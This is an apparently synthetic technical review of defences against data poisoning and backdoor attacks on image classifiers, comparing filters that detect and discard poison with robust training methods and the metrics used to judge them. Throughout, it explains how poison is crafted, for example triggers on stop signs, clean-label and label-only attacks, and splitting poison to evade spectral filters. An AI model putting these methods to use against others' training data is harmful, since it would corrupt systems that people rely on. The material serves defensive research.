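# Defences against data poisoning: classifying attack samples correctly versus detecting and discarding them

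## What is poisoned data, and what can a defence against it promise?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that a model trained on the set misbehaves. Some defences try to find the attacker's examples and discard them before the final training run. Others leave them in and change the training or prediction step so that the model still gives right answers. These may be two solutions to one problem or solutions to two different problems, depending on what each approach aims to achieve, and the literature is less clear about that than one might expect.

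Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. In supervised training, a developer collects many inputs, pairs each with the label it ought to get, and feeds them to a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or even billions of adjustable numbers known as weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answer lies from the given label, and the training algorithm looks for weights that make the total loss small. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal as

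$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, $x_i$ is one of $S$ inputs, $z_i$ is its label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Every example adds one term to the sum, and no term depends on whether the label is true. The developer then tries the network on a validation set, examples held back from training, and puts it to work if it labels enough of them correctly. An attacker can exploit both steps. The training algorithm fits whatever labels it receives, and the validation set contains only the kinds of input that the developer thought to collect.

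Poisoned data can get into training sets because few developers make all their own data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that developers collect much of it from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists a few attacks outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family until the system misclassified that family. These attacks were possible because all three systems kept learning from new data after release.

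### Three aims of poisoning

The attacker's simplest aim is to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, call it indiscriminate. In an early example, researchers planted spam emails full of words that normally occur in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to block legitimate messages. Label flipping, which changes only the labels, can also work, but the attacker may have to change a large share of the training set. Availability attacks are fairly easy to notice because they lower the model's ordinary test scores.

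A targeted attack leaves those scores alone and changes the answer to one input, or a few, that the attacker has picked in advance. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this without touching any label. The attacker takes a target image $x_t$ and an ordinary image $x_b$ from some other class, and searches for a poisoned image $x$ that minimises

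$$\|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

where $f$ gives the network's internal representation of an image and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in the network's representation, and the second keeps it looking like the ordinary image, whose label it carries. Training then assigns that region of the representation to the wrong class, and the target goes with it. One such image was enough when the victim reused an existing network and retrained it for a new task. Training from scratch took about 50.

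Backdoors are the third kind, and most of the defences in later sections address them. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned samples and shows only when an input carries the attacker's trigger, such as a patch, a word or a style. The attacker need not choose the victim input in advance, because the trigger works on any input.

### One backdoor, from the altered photograph to the misread sign

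For the street-sign experiment in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues used photographs of American traffic signs and tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. In the case that later papers describe most often, the attacker adds the yellow square to photographs of stop signs, changes their labels from "stop" to "speed limit" and puts them in the training set.

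During training, the loss on these samples falls only if the network labels a picture of a stop sign "speed limit". The network cannot use the red octagon for this, because thousands of clean samples link the octagon to "stop". The yellow square is the easiest feature for distinguishing the doctored pictures, so the network learns a rule in which the square overrides the octagon. The developer's validation set contains no yellow squares, so validation doesn't reveal the backdoor. In the experiment, accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, too little to raise suspicion. When the attacker later sticks a Post-it on a real stop sign and a car's camera photographs it, the backdoored network classifies the triggered input as a speed limit.

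The attacker in that study was a company to which the victim had outsourced all of its training, and its main tool was a poisoned training set. Goldblum and colleagues credit a second 2017 paper, by Chen and others, with showing that an attacker who can only contribute data can do the same thing with far fewer poisoned samples.

A person who looked through the training set would catch this attack, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is plainly wrong. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) describes an attack without that weakness, in which poisoned images of birds carry the correct label, "bird". Adding a trigger to an ordinary picture of a bird achieves little, because the network can learn to recognise the bird without it. So the attacker first makes the picture hard to classify, for instance by nudging its pixels towards other classes in a way that a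 person hardly notices, and then adds the trigger. The trigger is now the most dependable sign that the label is "bird", so the trained network also classifies a picture of a dog as "bird" when the trigger is added to it.

This is a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned sample keeps a label that looks right. According to NIST, it usually takes more poisoned samples than a mislabelling attack but doesn't require control over labels, which attackers often lack. For example, when someone uploads a malicious file to a malware-sharing service, antivirus software labels it. Defenders have given clean-label attacks too little attention. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the great majority tested only against mislabelled poison.

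### Two meanings of "classified correctly"

A defence that leaves the poison in the training set is supposed to make the model classify attack samples correctly. "Attack samples" can mean the poisoned training samples. If the training set contains a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit", the trained model should classify that picture as "stop" despite the false label. The term can also mean triggered inputs that arrive after training. If a car encounters a real stop sign with a Post-it on it, the model should classify the sign as "stop".

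With mislabelled poison, a model that classifies the poisoned training samples correctly tends to classify later triggered inputs correctly too, since the two look much alike. This doesn't hold for clean-label poison, where the training samples carry no false label for the model to resist or for a defence to correct. A network can correctly label every poisoned bird as a bird and still call a triggered dog a bird. It acquires the backdoor by learning to classify the poisoned samples correctly. Anyone who relies on the model therefore needs it to classify triggered inputs correctly, and its accuracy on the poisoned samples matters only so far as it helps achieve that.

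### When a defence acts, what it does, and what it promises

The survey by Goldblum and colleagues sorts defences into three groups: methods that detect poisoning in the data or the model, methods that repair a poisoned model, and training procedures that keep poison from taking effect. The survey by Cinà and colleagues uses six families, which it reduces to cleaning the data or modifying the model. Both schemes work well enough as an index, but each combines three questions that have separate answers.

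A defence can act before training, during it, after it, or when a new input arrives. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work on a model after training and 33% during training, while few work on the data beforehand. Some defences can be hard to classify this way. Their review lists spectral signatures, a well-known filter, as an in-training defence, while *BackdoorBench*, the benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), lists it as post-training. Either label is defensible because the filter trains a network, inspects it for traces of poison, deletes samples and trains again.

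Defences also differ in what they do with a suspect sample. The defender can discard it, relabel it, give it less weight in the loss, or keep it and limit its effect in another way, such as by a vote among many models. The usual terms are misleading because a method called "sanitisation" may leave the attacker's samples in the data. One defence gives each training sample the most common label among its nearest neighbours. It discards nothing, but Goldblum and colleagues file it under "identifying poisoned data", and NIST puts label cleaning under "sanitization" beside methods that delete samples. Newer papers also use one term for both removing and changing samples. The "poison filter" in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) removes samples or relabels them, and sanitisation in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026)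 may "identify, remove, or revise" them.

Defences also differ in what they promise for a triggered input. The strongest promise is that the input will get its true label. A weaker one is that it will not get the attacker's label, though it may get another wrong one. A third is that the system will reject the input and refuse to answer. Among defences that act on new inputs, Wu and colleagues distinguish those that detect and reject a triggered input from those that recover the prediction that fits its clean features. Some defences also come with a certificate, a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget. The usual certificate, as Goldblum and colleagues describe it, guarantees that a prediction would stay the same if the attacker had changed up to some number of training samples, but not that the prediction is correct.

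Whether a "detect and discard" defence can still lead to a correct label depends on what it discards. If it discards a training sample, the user loses one example out of thousands and the resulting model can still label every input, but discarding a new input leaves somebody without an answer.

### Measuring the promise

How two defences compare can depend on whether we measure how often the attack succeeds or how often the model classifies triggered images correctly. In an invented example, a developer tests two defences against the same backdoor with 1,000 triggered images, none of which belongs to the attacker's chosen class. Under defence A, the model gives 40 images the attacker's label, 900 their true label and 60 some other wrong label. Under defence B, the counts are 40, 520 and 440.

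The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, and it is 4% for both defences. Robust accuracy is the share that get their true label, which is 90% for A and 52% for B. If the images are stop signs and the attacker wanted them labelled "speed limit", both defences nearly always prevent that, but with B the car still misreads almost half the signs. A defence that refused 960 of the 1,000 images and gave the attacker's label to the other 40 would also have an attack success rate of 4%, but its robust accuracy would be zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on who handles the refused images.

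Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly. It must be measured separately, on images without the trigger, to show how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

Filters have their own measures, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose the training set in the example held 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and a filter flagged 450 of the poisoned images and 990 of the 49,500 clean ones. Its true-positive rate would be 90% and its false-positive rate 2%, and 50 poisoned images would remain. The developer can't tell from these rates whether 50 are enough for the backdoor to work, and has to retrain the model and test it again on the triggered images.

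Many papers don't report whether a defended model gives poisoned inputs their true labels. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) counts a defence as successful if it keeps accuracy on clean inputs and brings the attack success rate to about zero. By that standard, A and B would be equally good. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, gives formulas for clean accuracy and attack success rate but not for robust accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report attack success rate, while 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is not among the metrics they list by name. Some papers do report it under other names, such as "poisoned sample accuracy" in *BDFirewall* (2025) and "poisoned accuracy" in *Certifying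 Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

Attack success rate and robust accuracy can add up to at most 1, and Wu and colleagues use the shortfall to measure how badly a defence fails to recover true labels. In the example, the shortfall is 0.06 for defence A and 0.44 for B. They also use two summary scores. The defence effectiveness rate, which they adopt from an earlier paper, is the fall in attack success rate, minus any fall in clean accuracy, plus 1, all divided by two. The robust improvement rate, which they add, replaces the fall in attack success rate with the rise in robust accuracy. If the undefended model in the example gave 950 images the attacker's label and 40 their true one, and neither defence reduced clean accuracy, both would score 0.955 for effectiveness, but A would score 0.93 for improvement and B 0.74.

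In Wu and colleagues' real experiments, the shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and grew through GTSRB (43 classes of traffic sign) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) to Tiny ImageNet (200). They attribute this to the number of classes, since more classes leave more ways to be wrong, and that is probably part of the reason. But one of their standard networks, trained on Tiny ImageNet without any poison, labels only about 58% of clean images correctly, against 94% on CIFAR-10. Much of the shortfall on Tiny ImageNet would therefore exist without an attacker, so robust accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

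That comparison also raises a doubt about the division between the two kinds of defence, since they may have the same goal and differ only in method. A developer who deletes the doctored stop signs and retrains wants a model that ignores a yellow Post-it and reads the sign underneath. A developer who keeps them and alters the training procedure wants the same model. Both can run the test with the 1,000 triggered images, and both would like the score of a network trained without the poisoned data. Robust accuracy may therefore suit defences that discard poison as well as those that leave it in the data, even though true- and false-positive rates seem the natural measure for the former.

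## How do defences find and discard poisoned samples?

A filter gives every training sample a score that should be higher for poisoned samples, then deletes those that score above a threshold. The developer trains a new model on the rest. Most filters compute the score from a model already trained on the full, possibly poisoned data. That model may well contain the backdoor, which helps the filter find the poison. A model with the backdoor has learned to respond strongly to the trigger, so images that contain the trigger tend to have unusual internal representations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each input.

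### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, described one of the earliest filters of this kind. The developer trains a network on everything and then takes one class at a time. For each image $x_i$ with that label, one of the network's later layers supplies a representation $R(x_i)$. The algorithm subtracts the class average $\bar R$, finds the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most, and scores each image by its squared projection onto that direction:

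$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\right)^2$$

In each class, the defence deletes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the developer thinks the attacker could have added. The developer then trains a new network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, adding 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 74% to 99.8% of triggered images, depending on the trigger and the classes. The filter left between 0 and 57 of the 250 poisoned images in the data, and after retraining, the network's attack success rate was within about 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data. A filter can therefore work without finding every poisoned image. The filter missed the most in the run with the weakest backdoor, as expected if the score measures how strongly the network has learned the trigger.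 The same calculation on raw pixels didn't work, because photographs ordinarily differ from one another far more than a small trigger changes them.

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker has chosen, so the algorithm removes the same number of images from each of the ten classes. With an estimate of 250 poisoned images, it deletes 375 per class, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

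### When the poison stops standing out

A small calculation shows when the direction of greatest variance will point to the poison. Suppose the clean images of a class have variance 1 in every direction, a share $e$ of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned images have the same spread but a mean that lies $D$ standard deviations away. The variance along the line between the two means is then

$$1 + e(1-e)D^2$$

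With $e = 0.05$ and $D = 6$, the poison adds 1.71 to the variance along this line, making it 2.71 compared with 1 in every other direction, so the algorithm finds the line easily. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a cut halfway between the two means removes nearly all the poison and almost no clean images. With $D = 1$, the poison adds only 0.0475. In a class of 5,000 images and a representation with dozens of dimensions, chance alone produces directions with more extra variance than that. Even knowing the right direction would help little, because a cut that caught 84% of the poison would also remove half the clean images.

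The added variance also depends on the poisoned share $e$. At $D = 6$, reducing that share from 5% to 1% cuts the added variance from 1.71 to 0.36. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two groups if $D^2$ is at least $6/e$, which for 5% poison means a shift of about 11 standard deviations. The proof also covers distributions that are far from bell-shaped, so the filter often works with smaller shifts than the proof requires.

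Real clean data vary more in some directions than in others. If the photographs in the example differ greatly in lighting, and this gives another direction a natural variance of 4, the algorithm will choose that direction over the one with a variance of 2.71. It will then delete clean photographs with unusual lighting and keep the poisoned ones.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that spectral filtering often fails to remove the poison. They added images of trucks, each with one altered pixel, to the "deer" class of CIFAR-10. With 250 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 89% without a defence and 88% after filtering. With 125, filtering raised the rate from 63% to 83% because it deleted clean images, which increased the poisoned share of the remaining data. An attacker can also hide the poison by dividing it into groups, each with a different altered pixel, and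 using all the pixels together after training. Each group then shifts the data only slightly, in a different direction.

To fix this, SPECTRE estimates how much the clean images vary in each direction and rescales the data so that this variance is 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance in the lighting direction shrinks from 4 to 1, while the variance in the poison direction stays at 2.71. The estimate has to be robust, meaning that a small share of bad samples can't change it much. An ordinary estimate would include the poison, and rescaling by it would shrink 2.71 to 1 as well. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) states formally that after ordinary rescaling all directions look alike, so the search picks one at random. In one of Hayase and colleagues' tests, with 125 poisoned images in three groups, the filter removed none of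 them without rescaling, 37 with ordinary rescaling and 123 with robust rescaling.

SPECTRE first reduces the representation to fewer dimensions, because robust estimation in thousands of dimensions needs far more images than a class contains. The number of dimensions is chosen separately for each dataset. SPECTRE also replaces the squared projection with a score that takes several directions into account, since poison in several groups doesn't lie along one line. In the two single-pixel tests above, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.1% or less. It also removed all 125 poisoned images in a label-consistent attack where spectral filtering removed only one.

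### Clusters and neighbours

Activation clustering looks for a second group of samples within a class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network gives the label "speed limit" to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs bearing a Post-it note for different reasons. They expected this difference to appear in the activations of the network's last hidden layer. They reduce each sample's activations to a few dimensions and divide every class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. In their experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned and clean samples landed in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

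K-means with two centres produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is suspect. Two signs are that one cluster is much smaller than the other and that there is a clean gap between them. The most informative test, which also takes the most compute, is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the images in that cluster. If they are doctored stop signs, the new model will mostly classify them as "stop". This reveals the true label as well as the attack, so the developer could correct the samples instead of deleting them.

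Defences can flag clean samples as poisoned. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), clustering was tested on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 in five training runs that differed only in their random seed. It flagged 3.5% of the data in one run, 3.0% in another and nothing in the other three.

Nearest-neighbour filters compare a sample's label with the labels of nearby samples. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes one designed against the targeted attack of Shafahi and colleagues. The filter finds each sample's $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's representation and deletes the sample if its label isn't the most common one among them. When the target is an aeroplane and the poison is a picture of a frog, the poison is labelled "frog" but most of its neighbours are aeroplanes, so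 the filter deletes it. If $k$ is more than twice the number of poisoned samples, they can't form a majority in any neighbourhood. With $k = 5{,}000$, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. However, the network that supplied the representations had been trained only on clean data, which many defenders don't have.

The filter also needs enough clean samples of the target's true class to outvote the poison. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes a stronger version of the attack and reports that most of the poison gets through the filter when poisoned samples outnumber the clean samples of that class. In one small fine-tuning set, stopping the attack completely meant discarding more than 70 samples, 45 of them clean.

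### Guessing the poison rate

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE rank samples but don't determine how many are poisoned, so the defender has to estimate that number. Deleting 1.5 times the estimate allows for some error. If the defender expects 100 poisoned images in a class that really has 250, the filter deletes 150, and at least 100 poisoned images remain even if the ranking is perfect. In Hayase and colleagues' single-pixel attack, 125 poisoned images were enough for a 63% success rate. If the estimate is too high, the filter deletes clean data unnecessarily.

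Activation clustering doesn't require an exact figure for how much of the data is poisoned, but it assumes that the poison forms the smaller cluster. The nearest-neighbour filter needs only an upper limit on the amount of poison to set $k$. Other methods avoid the estimate by setting their threshold from samples that the defender knows to be clean, but the defender then needs a source of such samples.

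### Looking for clean samples instead

A reference set for detecting poisoned samples can be small, but it has to be very clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector that learns from 100 trusted images how the frequency patterns of clean and doctored images differ. It caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

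People checking images by hand catch some kinds of poisoning much better than others. Zeng and colleagues gave 48 professional labellers sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The labellers missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, and about 11% when both image and label were altered. When only the image was altered, they missed over 86%, close to the rate for random guessing. Most of the automated outlier scores the researchers tried did better than the labellers on images of this last kind, but none was reliable across attacks, and several were sometimes worse than random selection at picking clean images. Under one clean-label attack, all 100 images that one method chose as most typical of the target class were poisoned.

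Meta-Sift looks for a modest number of samples that are almost certainly clean, rather than trying to find all the poison. It relies on the observation that a model trained on clean data does badly on poisoned data. For example, a model trained only on ordinary traffic signs will have a high loss on a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Meta-Sift therefore searches for the split of the dataset that gives a model trained on one part the highest possible loss on the other.

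Trying every split would take too long, so the method gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 that it adjusts gradually. A small auxiliary network computes the weight from the sample's loss. In each round, the main model takes a training step on the weighted samples, and the auxiliary network then shifts weight from high-loss samples to low-loss ones. Several such pairs of networks score randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the data, and the samples with the highest average weights in each class form the clean set.

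Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and each time it picked 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. Its precision falls as the set grows. On GTSRB, it could pick about 4,000 clean images under a label-flipping attack, but only about 2,000 (5% of the dataset) with high precision under a clean-label backdoor. That is too few to train a good classifier from scratch, so Meta-Sift usually serves as the first stage of another defence. In one test, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of the poisoned samples when Meta-Sift supplied its 100 reference images, compared with 89.3% when the images were known to be clean and 44.9% when they were drawn at random.

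### Detection rates in 2025 and 2026

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) uses a clean reference set of 30 images per class. For each training image, it finds the mix of the 30 trusted images' representations that comes closest to the image's own representation, then subtracts that mix. The remainder is the part of the image that clean examples don't explain. If many images in one class have remainders that point in the same direction, a shared trigger is a likely cause. A large remainder alone isn't suspicious, since 30 images can't cover everything a class contains. SCR measures this shared shift in every class and, where it is unusually large, deletes the images that lie further along it than the trusted images do.

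Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors by rerunning them all on up to twelve attacks per dataset. PSBD (2025) measures how predictions change when parts of the network are randomly switched off, and FLARE (2025) checks several layers for unusual activity. AGPD uses the geometry of gradients, which determine how a network's weights change during training. Confusion Training adds mislabelled clean samples so that ordinary images become hard to learn while the trigger stays easy. SAM-Beatrix changes the training algorithm to strengthen the trigger's traces. The table gives average true-positive and false-positive rates.

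| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
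| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

SPECTRE had an advantage here because Yang and colleagues supplied the target class and the number of poisoned samples. The averages also hide how much most detectors' results vary between attacks. On CIFAR-10, FLARE caught 97.8% of the poison in one attack without flagging any clean images, but 7% in the original BadNets attack. Older filters' results vary too. In *RPP* (2026), spectral signatures caught 93.1% of BadNets poison but 12.1% of the poison in Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Activation clustering caught 9.3% of the Narcissus poison while flagging 26.7% of the clean data.

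SCR caught at least 98% of poisoned samples in every test, and after retraining the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three datasets. But its search for an unusual class assumes that the attacker has only one target, and without that step the false-positive rate rises to between 47% and 63%. Its false positives are also unevenly spread across classes. On CIFAR-10, a 2% false-positive rate would discard nearly 1,000 clean images. If they all came from the attacked class, that class would lose about a fifth of its clean examples. Accuracy on the attacked class was 93.0% after SCR, compared with 95.3% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images.

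### Backdoors made only of wrong labels

All these detectors examine a model trained on the suspect data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, October 2026) shows that this approach can fail badly when the attacker changes only labels. It studies FLIP, an attack in which no training image carries the trigger. The attacker trains a network on conventionally backdoored data, records how its weights change, and works out which wrong labels on clean images would make another network's weights change in a similar way. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 caused the network to classify 99.7% of truck images carrying the trigger as deer.

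Dey and Islam varied only the network that supplied the representations for the nearest-neighbour check. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for a useless check. In an attack that labelled dogs as cats, it was 55% with the poisoned model, 97% with DINOv2 (a public image model trained without labels), and 99.5% with a network of the same design as the poisoned one but trained on the correct labels. The poisoned model had learned from the false labels to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats.

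Dey and Islam's best filter on DINOv2 compares each image with the average representation of every class and flags it if a class other than its labelled one fits much better. To catch 90% of the wrong labels in the truck attack, the filter discarded 69 clean images, a false-positive rate of 0.14%. SPECTRE, activation clustering and spectral signatures, which all use the poisoned model's representations, had false-positive rates of 17.6%, 17.8% and 23.0% at the settings where they first caught 90%. In the dog attack, the rate was 4.3% for the DINOv2 filter and 48.7% for activation clustering, while SPECTRE and spectral signatures never reached 90% even after discarding half of every class. SPECTRE did much better when it was given the target class.

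These settings required knowing which labels were wrong. With a threshold that a defender could use in practice, the filter caught 91.3% of the wrong labels in the truck attack and 67.7% in the dog attack. In retraining tests, filtering on DINOv2 cut the attack success rate to 0.2% for trucks but only to 24.3% for dogs, compared with 6.1% for a network trained on correct labels.

An auxiliary model doesn't help every kind of filter. Activation clustering got worse when Dey and Islam moved it to DINOv2, because the method depends on the traces that a learned trigger leaves in the poisoned model. The auxiliary model must also suit the data. DINOv2 already separates the classes of CIFAR-10 well, but it may do less well with medical scans or satellite images, which Dey and Islam didn't test.

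In this attack, every image the filter deletes is a good photograph with the wrong label. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, but they suggest relabelling such images, giving them less weight, or training with a loss that tolerates wrong labels.

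## How can a model train on poisoned data and still label triggered inputs correctly?

Robust training tries to produce a sound model from data that still contains poisoned samples. To read a stop sign with a yellow square as "stop", the network has to rely on the octagon, even though the square predicts some of the training labels better. Some methods change how the network learns from every sample. Others pick out samples that look suspicious and give them less weight, remove their labels, or train the network to do the opposite of what it would learn from them.

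### Treating every sample alike

Developers routinely flip and crop training images at random so that a network learns general features instead of memorising pictures. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested whether stronger alterations also weaken poison. Mixup blends two images like a double exposure and blends their labels in the same proportion. Cutout blanks out a random patch. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image into another:

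$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the share of the picture that comes from $x_i$. If $x_i$ is a doctored stop sign, the rectangle may cover the yellow square, leaving a plain octagon labelled mostly "speed limit", which conflicts with thousands of clean samples. If the square instead lands in a picture of a yield sign, the label is mostly "yield". Either way, the square predicts "speed limit" less reliably, which encourages the network to use the rest of the picture.

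To test this against a backdoor, Borgnia and colleagues put a small patch on images from one class of CIFAR-10 and left the labels unchanged. When every image in the class carried the patch, the attack success rate was 100% with ordinary training, 100% with mixup and 36% with CutMix. Mixup leaves the whole patch visible in the blended image, whose label still includes part of the original one. CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the network could no longer recognise the class just by its patch.

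Gradient clipping with noise limits what any one sample can do. Each sample has a gradient, the direction and distance in which it would move the network's weights. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a method designed to protect the privacy of training data, shortens every gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$ and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

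where $B$ is the number of samples in the step and $\eta$ the step size. A doctored stop sign that would have moved the weights twenty times as far as an ordinary one now moves them no further than the limit, and the noise blurs what remains. The few samples that link the square to "speed limit" may then be too weak to override the many that link the octagon to "stop". But an unusual clean photograph loses its influence in the same way, so the network also learns less about rare cases.

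Borgnia and colleagues compared these methods as defences against Witches' Brew, a clean-label targeted attack also known as gradient matching. The attack makes small changes to 1% of the training images so that their combined gradient resembles the one that would teach the network a wrong label for the target. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepares the poison using a network trained with the same defence. MaxUp, which appears in the table with cutout, makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

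| Training method | Attack success | Success of adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flips and crops | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The title's claim of "without an accuracy tradeoff" holds for CutMix against the patch, but less well against the adaptive attack. Mixup of two images barely lowers accuracy, but the adaptive attack still succeeds 72% of the time. The methods that resist it best reduce accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points.

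### Rehearsing the attack during training

An augmentation alters images at random. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, alter them on purpose, by running a poisoning attack inside each training step. They adapted the idea from adversarial training, which hardens a network against altered inputs by showing it such inputs as it learns. The loop works as follows:

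1. Draw a small batch of training images with their given labels.
2. Put each image into a "poison" group with probability $s$, and otherwise into a "target" group.
3. Pick a wrong label for the targets. For gradient matching, this is the commonest label in the poison group.
4. Run an attack on the current network: change the poison group's images slightly, so that training on them would push the targets towards the wrong label.
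5. Recombine the two groups, with every image keeping the label it came with, and update the network on the result.
6. Start again with a new batch, until training ends.

The simulated attacker chooses poison $x_p$ to minimise the loss $\mathcal{L}(x_t, y_t, \theta(x_p))$ of a target $x_t$ under the wrong label $y_t$. The defender could try to maximise that loss, which would only penalise the wrong label, but Geiping and colleagues instead minimise the loss under the target's correct label, which trains the model directly to give the right answer. The defender doesn't need to know which samples the real attacker altered, because the training loop draws on all of them to simulate attacks. The loop refines its poison for only 5 steps, compared with the real attacker's 250, but it attacks the actual network, while the real attacker has to work on a substitute.

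Geiping and colleagues examined how a network internally represents poisoned images that the attacker has moved close to the target. An undefended network learns the labels these images have in the training set, but the defended one ignores those labels and assigns the images to the class they resemble internally. In the frog example from Shafahi and colleagues' attack, the defended network would classify a doctored frog that resembles an aeroplane internally as an aeroplane, and would still classify the real aeroplane correctly.

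This training cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% in 20 trials, even though the attacker had prepared the poison on a network trained with the same defence. The success rate of MetaPoison, an attack not used in the training loop, fell from 69.5% to 10%. The defence is weaker when the developer retrains only a network's last layer. An improved version of the frog attack still succeeded in 90% of trials in this setting with $s = 0.25$. With $s = 0.75$ it succeeded in 10%, and clean accuracy was 88.6% instead of 92.0%. Two of the filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, stopped every attack in the same setting.

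The defender also has to choose what kind of change to train against. A limit on how much each pixel may change is a good model of subtle poison but a poor model of a sticker, so for patch triggers Geiping and colleagues pasted random patches into the training images. Patches of random noise reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 30% for a checkerboard trigger, but only from 80% to 66% for a small Firefox logo. Patches cut from other training images, which amounts to CutMix, reduced both rates to about 26%. With DP-SGD, the logo attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

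### Giving less weight to samples that fit badly

Trimmed-loss training ignores the samples that the current model finds hardest to fit. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, state the goal as

$$\min_{\theta,\,S}\ \sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(\theta) \qquad \text{with } |S| = \alpha n$$

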